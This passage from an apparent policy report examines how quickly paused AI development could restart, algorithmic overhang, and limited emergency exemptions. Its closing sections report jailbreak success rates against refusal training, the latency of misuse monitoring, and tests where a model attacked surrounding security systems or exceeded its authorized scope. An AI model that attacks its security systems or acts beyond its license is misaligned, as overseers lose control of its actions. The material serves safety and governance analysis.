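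Safety work took up that time. After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also did smaller training runs to look for bad behavior. The chips and researchers were available throughout, so a company that skipped the checks in an emergency could presumably restart sooner.

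The table gives lead times to the first useful output. The AI figures are rough judgments.

| Starting point | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Finished model, held back from release | Days |
| Halted training run, chips and staff in place | Days or weeks to restart, then up to several months to finish and test |
| No team or suitable chips | A year or more |
| No data center | Two years or more |
| Closed reactor | 3 to 5 years |
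| New reactor | 5 to 14 years |

### What would slow a restart

OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip could earn, say, $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for a year would mean losing about $1.75 billion in revenue. A company would more likely use them to run existing models for customers. It could return them to training fairly quickly, though some customers would lose service.

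Resuming training would take much longer if the company had sold the chips or split them among distant sites, because large training runs need many chips with very fast connections between them. The delay would be longest if nobody had built the data centers, since a new one needs a building, cooling and a grid connection as well as chips.

Teams can also break up, as Vogtle's did. The employees Anthropic is moving to safety work could return to their old jobs within days, but people who left for other companies might not come back.

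These losses would matter little in a slowdown of a few months. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down. This gives them good reason to stay ready to resume. If development can restart quickly, a government can wait to see whether an emergency is real before it ends a slowdown, but the slowdown also becomes easy to abandon.

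### Overhang and the catch-up calculation

Overhang is progress in inputs, such as chips and algorithms, that accumulates during a pause and lets AI development catch up quickly once the pause ends. If AI then improved quickly, safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

Suppose a slowdown stops only large training runs, while researchers keep improving algorithms. If those improvements let the same computing power do g times as much work each year, then after t years it does

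gᵗ

times as much. At 3 times a year, two years give 3² = 9. At 6 times a year, they give 6² = 36. A company could then match a run that had needed 100,000 chips with about 11,000 in the first case, or 2,800 in the second.

Capability rises much more slowly than computing power, so the new model would not be 9 or 36 times as capable. Without the slowdown, developers would also have added chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year, or 25 times over two years. Combined with better algorithms, that would have given developers 225 to 900 times as much effective computing power. A company that resumed with its old chips would be well behind that trend, but one that had kept buying chips at the usual rate could catch up as fast as it could train a new model.

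How fast algorithms improve is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the rate from the falling cost of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities with their training compute and release dates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power so far, then averages the results using subjective weights.

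| Source | Improvement per year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 9 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 36 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 36 times (1 to 2,500) |
| The same, for the most efficient algorithms | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 81 times (9 to 1,600) |
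| MIRI | 60 times | 3,600 times |

MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level somebody has already reached. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, so it is probably a poor guide to how fast the leaders would advance after a pause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree on algorithmic progress of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, but one is a guess by Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. If so, a slowdown's rules on collecting data would matter too.

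Researchers might also make less progress without large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small models, all the innovations it tested together made training about 8 times as efficient. At the scale of 2023 models, it estimates that switching to an early transformer alone made training 352 times as efficient. Researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook an idea like the transformer, so 9 to 36 times may be too high for this kind of slowdown. But if they did find one, efficiency could jump when large runs resumed.

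The result changes greatly if research also slows or stops. The last column assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times more computing power than it did the year before, a rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Research during a two-year stop | Gain with the same chips | Gain with the same budget for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 9 to 36 times | 15 to 61 times |
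| Continues at half speed | 3 to 6 times | 5 to 10 times |
| Stops | None | 1.7 times |

A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because people can test ideas on far fewer chips. If research continues, a fixed limit on chips gradually loses its effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

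According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that research done during Anthropic's current delay will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. If the amount of work the same chips can do grows 3- to 6-fold a year, six weeks of normal progress would increase it by 14 to 23 percent.

### Heninger's search for overhang

Heninger also looked for overhang in the history of other technologies and found no good examples. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, he searched the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track cost and production, and AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of technological progress. Together they contained several hundred graphs.

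He looked for a clear upward trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted this pattern as overhang only if something outside the technology caused the pause and better inputs drove the catch-up. He separately considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, almost reaching the old trend, before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, so the long gap may partly reflect a lack of interest.

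Progress in optical cables fit the pattern better, but it paused for a different kind of reason, since the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Heninger could not find production costs from before and after Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. He later examined navies after the treaties that limited warships between the world wars. The American figures seemed to show catch-up growth, but the data were unreliable, and the approach of war could explain the growth without any overhang.

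The evidence is thin because very few technologies have had a suitable test. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and pauses imposed from outside a field that later ended completely are rare. Heninger's search shows that overhang is uncommon, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens after a pause in a field whose inputs keep improving. mRNA vaccines show that accumulated progress can suddenly become useful, but nobody had paused their development.

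Heninger also suggests why overhang might be rare. Temporary bans often become longer ones, and governments usually keep some restrictions when they lift them. In 1974, biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They replaced the pause with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people and reduces spending on inputs. AI companies buy so many chips that a long halt would probably slow improvements in chips. These reasons apply well to a ban of several years but hardly at all to pauses like OpenAI's.

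### Four kinds of limited exemption

An emergency might not require ending a slowdown if a limited exemption could meet the need. The earlier cases include four kinds of exemption, with mixed results.

| Exemption | Did it stay limited? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorization of COVID products | Partly | The FDA could withdraw a product, but HHS kept extending the emergency declaration |
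| Phages for named patients | Yes | Each patient needed a separate request and a suitable phage |
| Germany's reactor reprieve | Yes | The law set a closing date, and a governing party opposed further delay |
| Medicare video visits from home | No | Patients and doctors relied on them, and few politicians wanted to end them |

An AI version of emergency authorization would license a model for one task, such as designing vaccines during a declared pandemic. The license should have its own end date, because the declaration might last for years. It should also depend on evidence, as the authorization of hydroxychloroquine eventually did. As in a controlled drug trial, some teams would get the withheld model and others the best released one. If the teams with the withheld model did no better, the license would end.

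Restricting the users would be closer to treating named patients. OpenAI already restricts who can use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which it opened first to a small group of testers, but it plans to expand access for defensive work. Phage treatment stayed small partly because suitable phages were scarce, whereas a company can open another account almost at once. An AI exemption would therefore need a cap on users, and someone who does not profit from adding users should approve each one.

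An expiry date is easy to enforce if the model stays on the developer's computers and people use it remotely, because the developer can cut them off in seconds. It is much weaker if an army or laboratory receives a copy of the weights, because it is hard to confirm that every copy has been deleted. Germany had no such difficulty in checking whether its reactors had stopped.

The telehealth extensions show that an expiry date alone may not be enough to end an exemption. Heninger's explanation of why temporary bans persist also applies to exemptions, because the people who won the exemption will still be there when it is due to expire. One safeguard is to require an outside body to approve each renewal, with the exemption ending automatically if that body does not act. The regulator in Amodei's proposed law could approve renewals if Congress created it, but it would need enough independence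 to refuse one during an emergency.

These limits work better for using an existing model than for training a new one. Closing a reactor ends its output, but a model trained because of an emergency still exists after the emergency ends. An exemption for training is therefore likely to have permanent effects unless the developer deletes the weights after spending a great deal of money to produce them.

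### Can a general model be kept to one purpose?

The main objection to licensing a general model for one task is that the license restricts what users may do but does not remove the model's other abilities, which they could misuse. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also help somebody attack a hospital, and a model that can design vaccines may also help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

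Developers can train the model to refuse forbidden requests. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement, but one request in 12 still succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

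1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that monitors for misuse. Even so, refusals alone would not make a model safe to give to anyone.

Monitoring works better with a small group of known users, because the developer can investigate anything suspicious and cut off the person responsible. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring models in research uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. That much extra computing seems acceptable in an emergency. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning, which may be too slow to stop an automated cyberattack.

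The model might also exceed its license without any user asking it to. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original task, while Astra never did. But the later GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, so a regulator would have to test each version separately.

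Another option is to train a specialized model instead. A model trained only on proteins cannot break into a computer network, so it is much easier to confine, though it could still help design a toxin. This could work for some problems in medicine or weather forecasting. It would help less with cyber defense, where the useful skill and the dangerous one are nearly the same, so the safety of an exemption would depend almost entirely on who had access and who was monitoring them.
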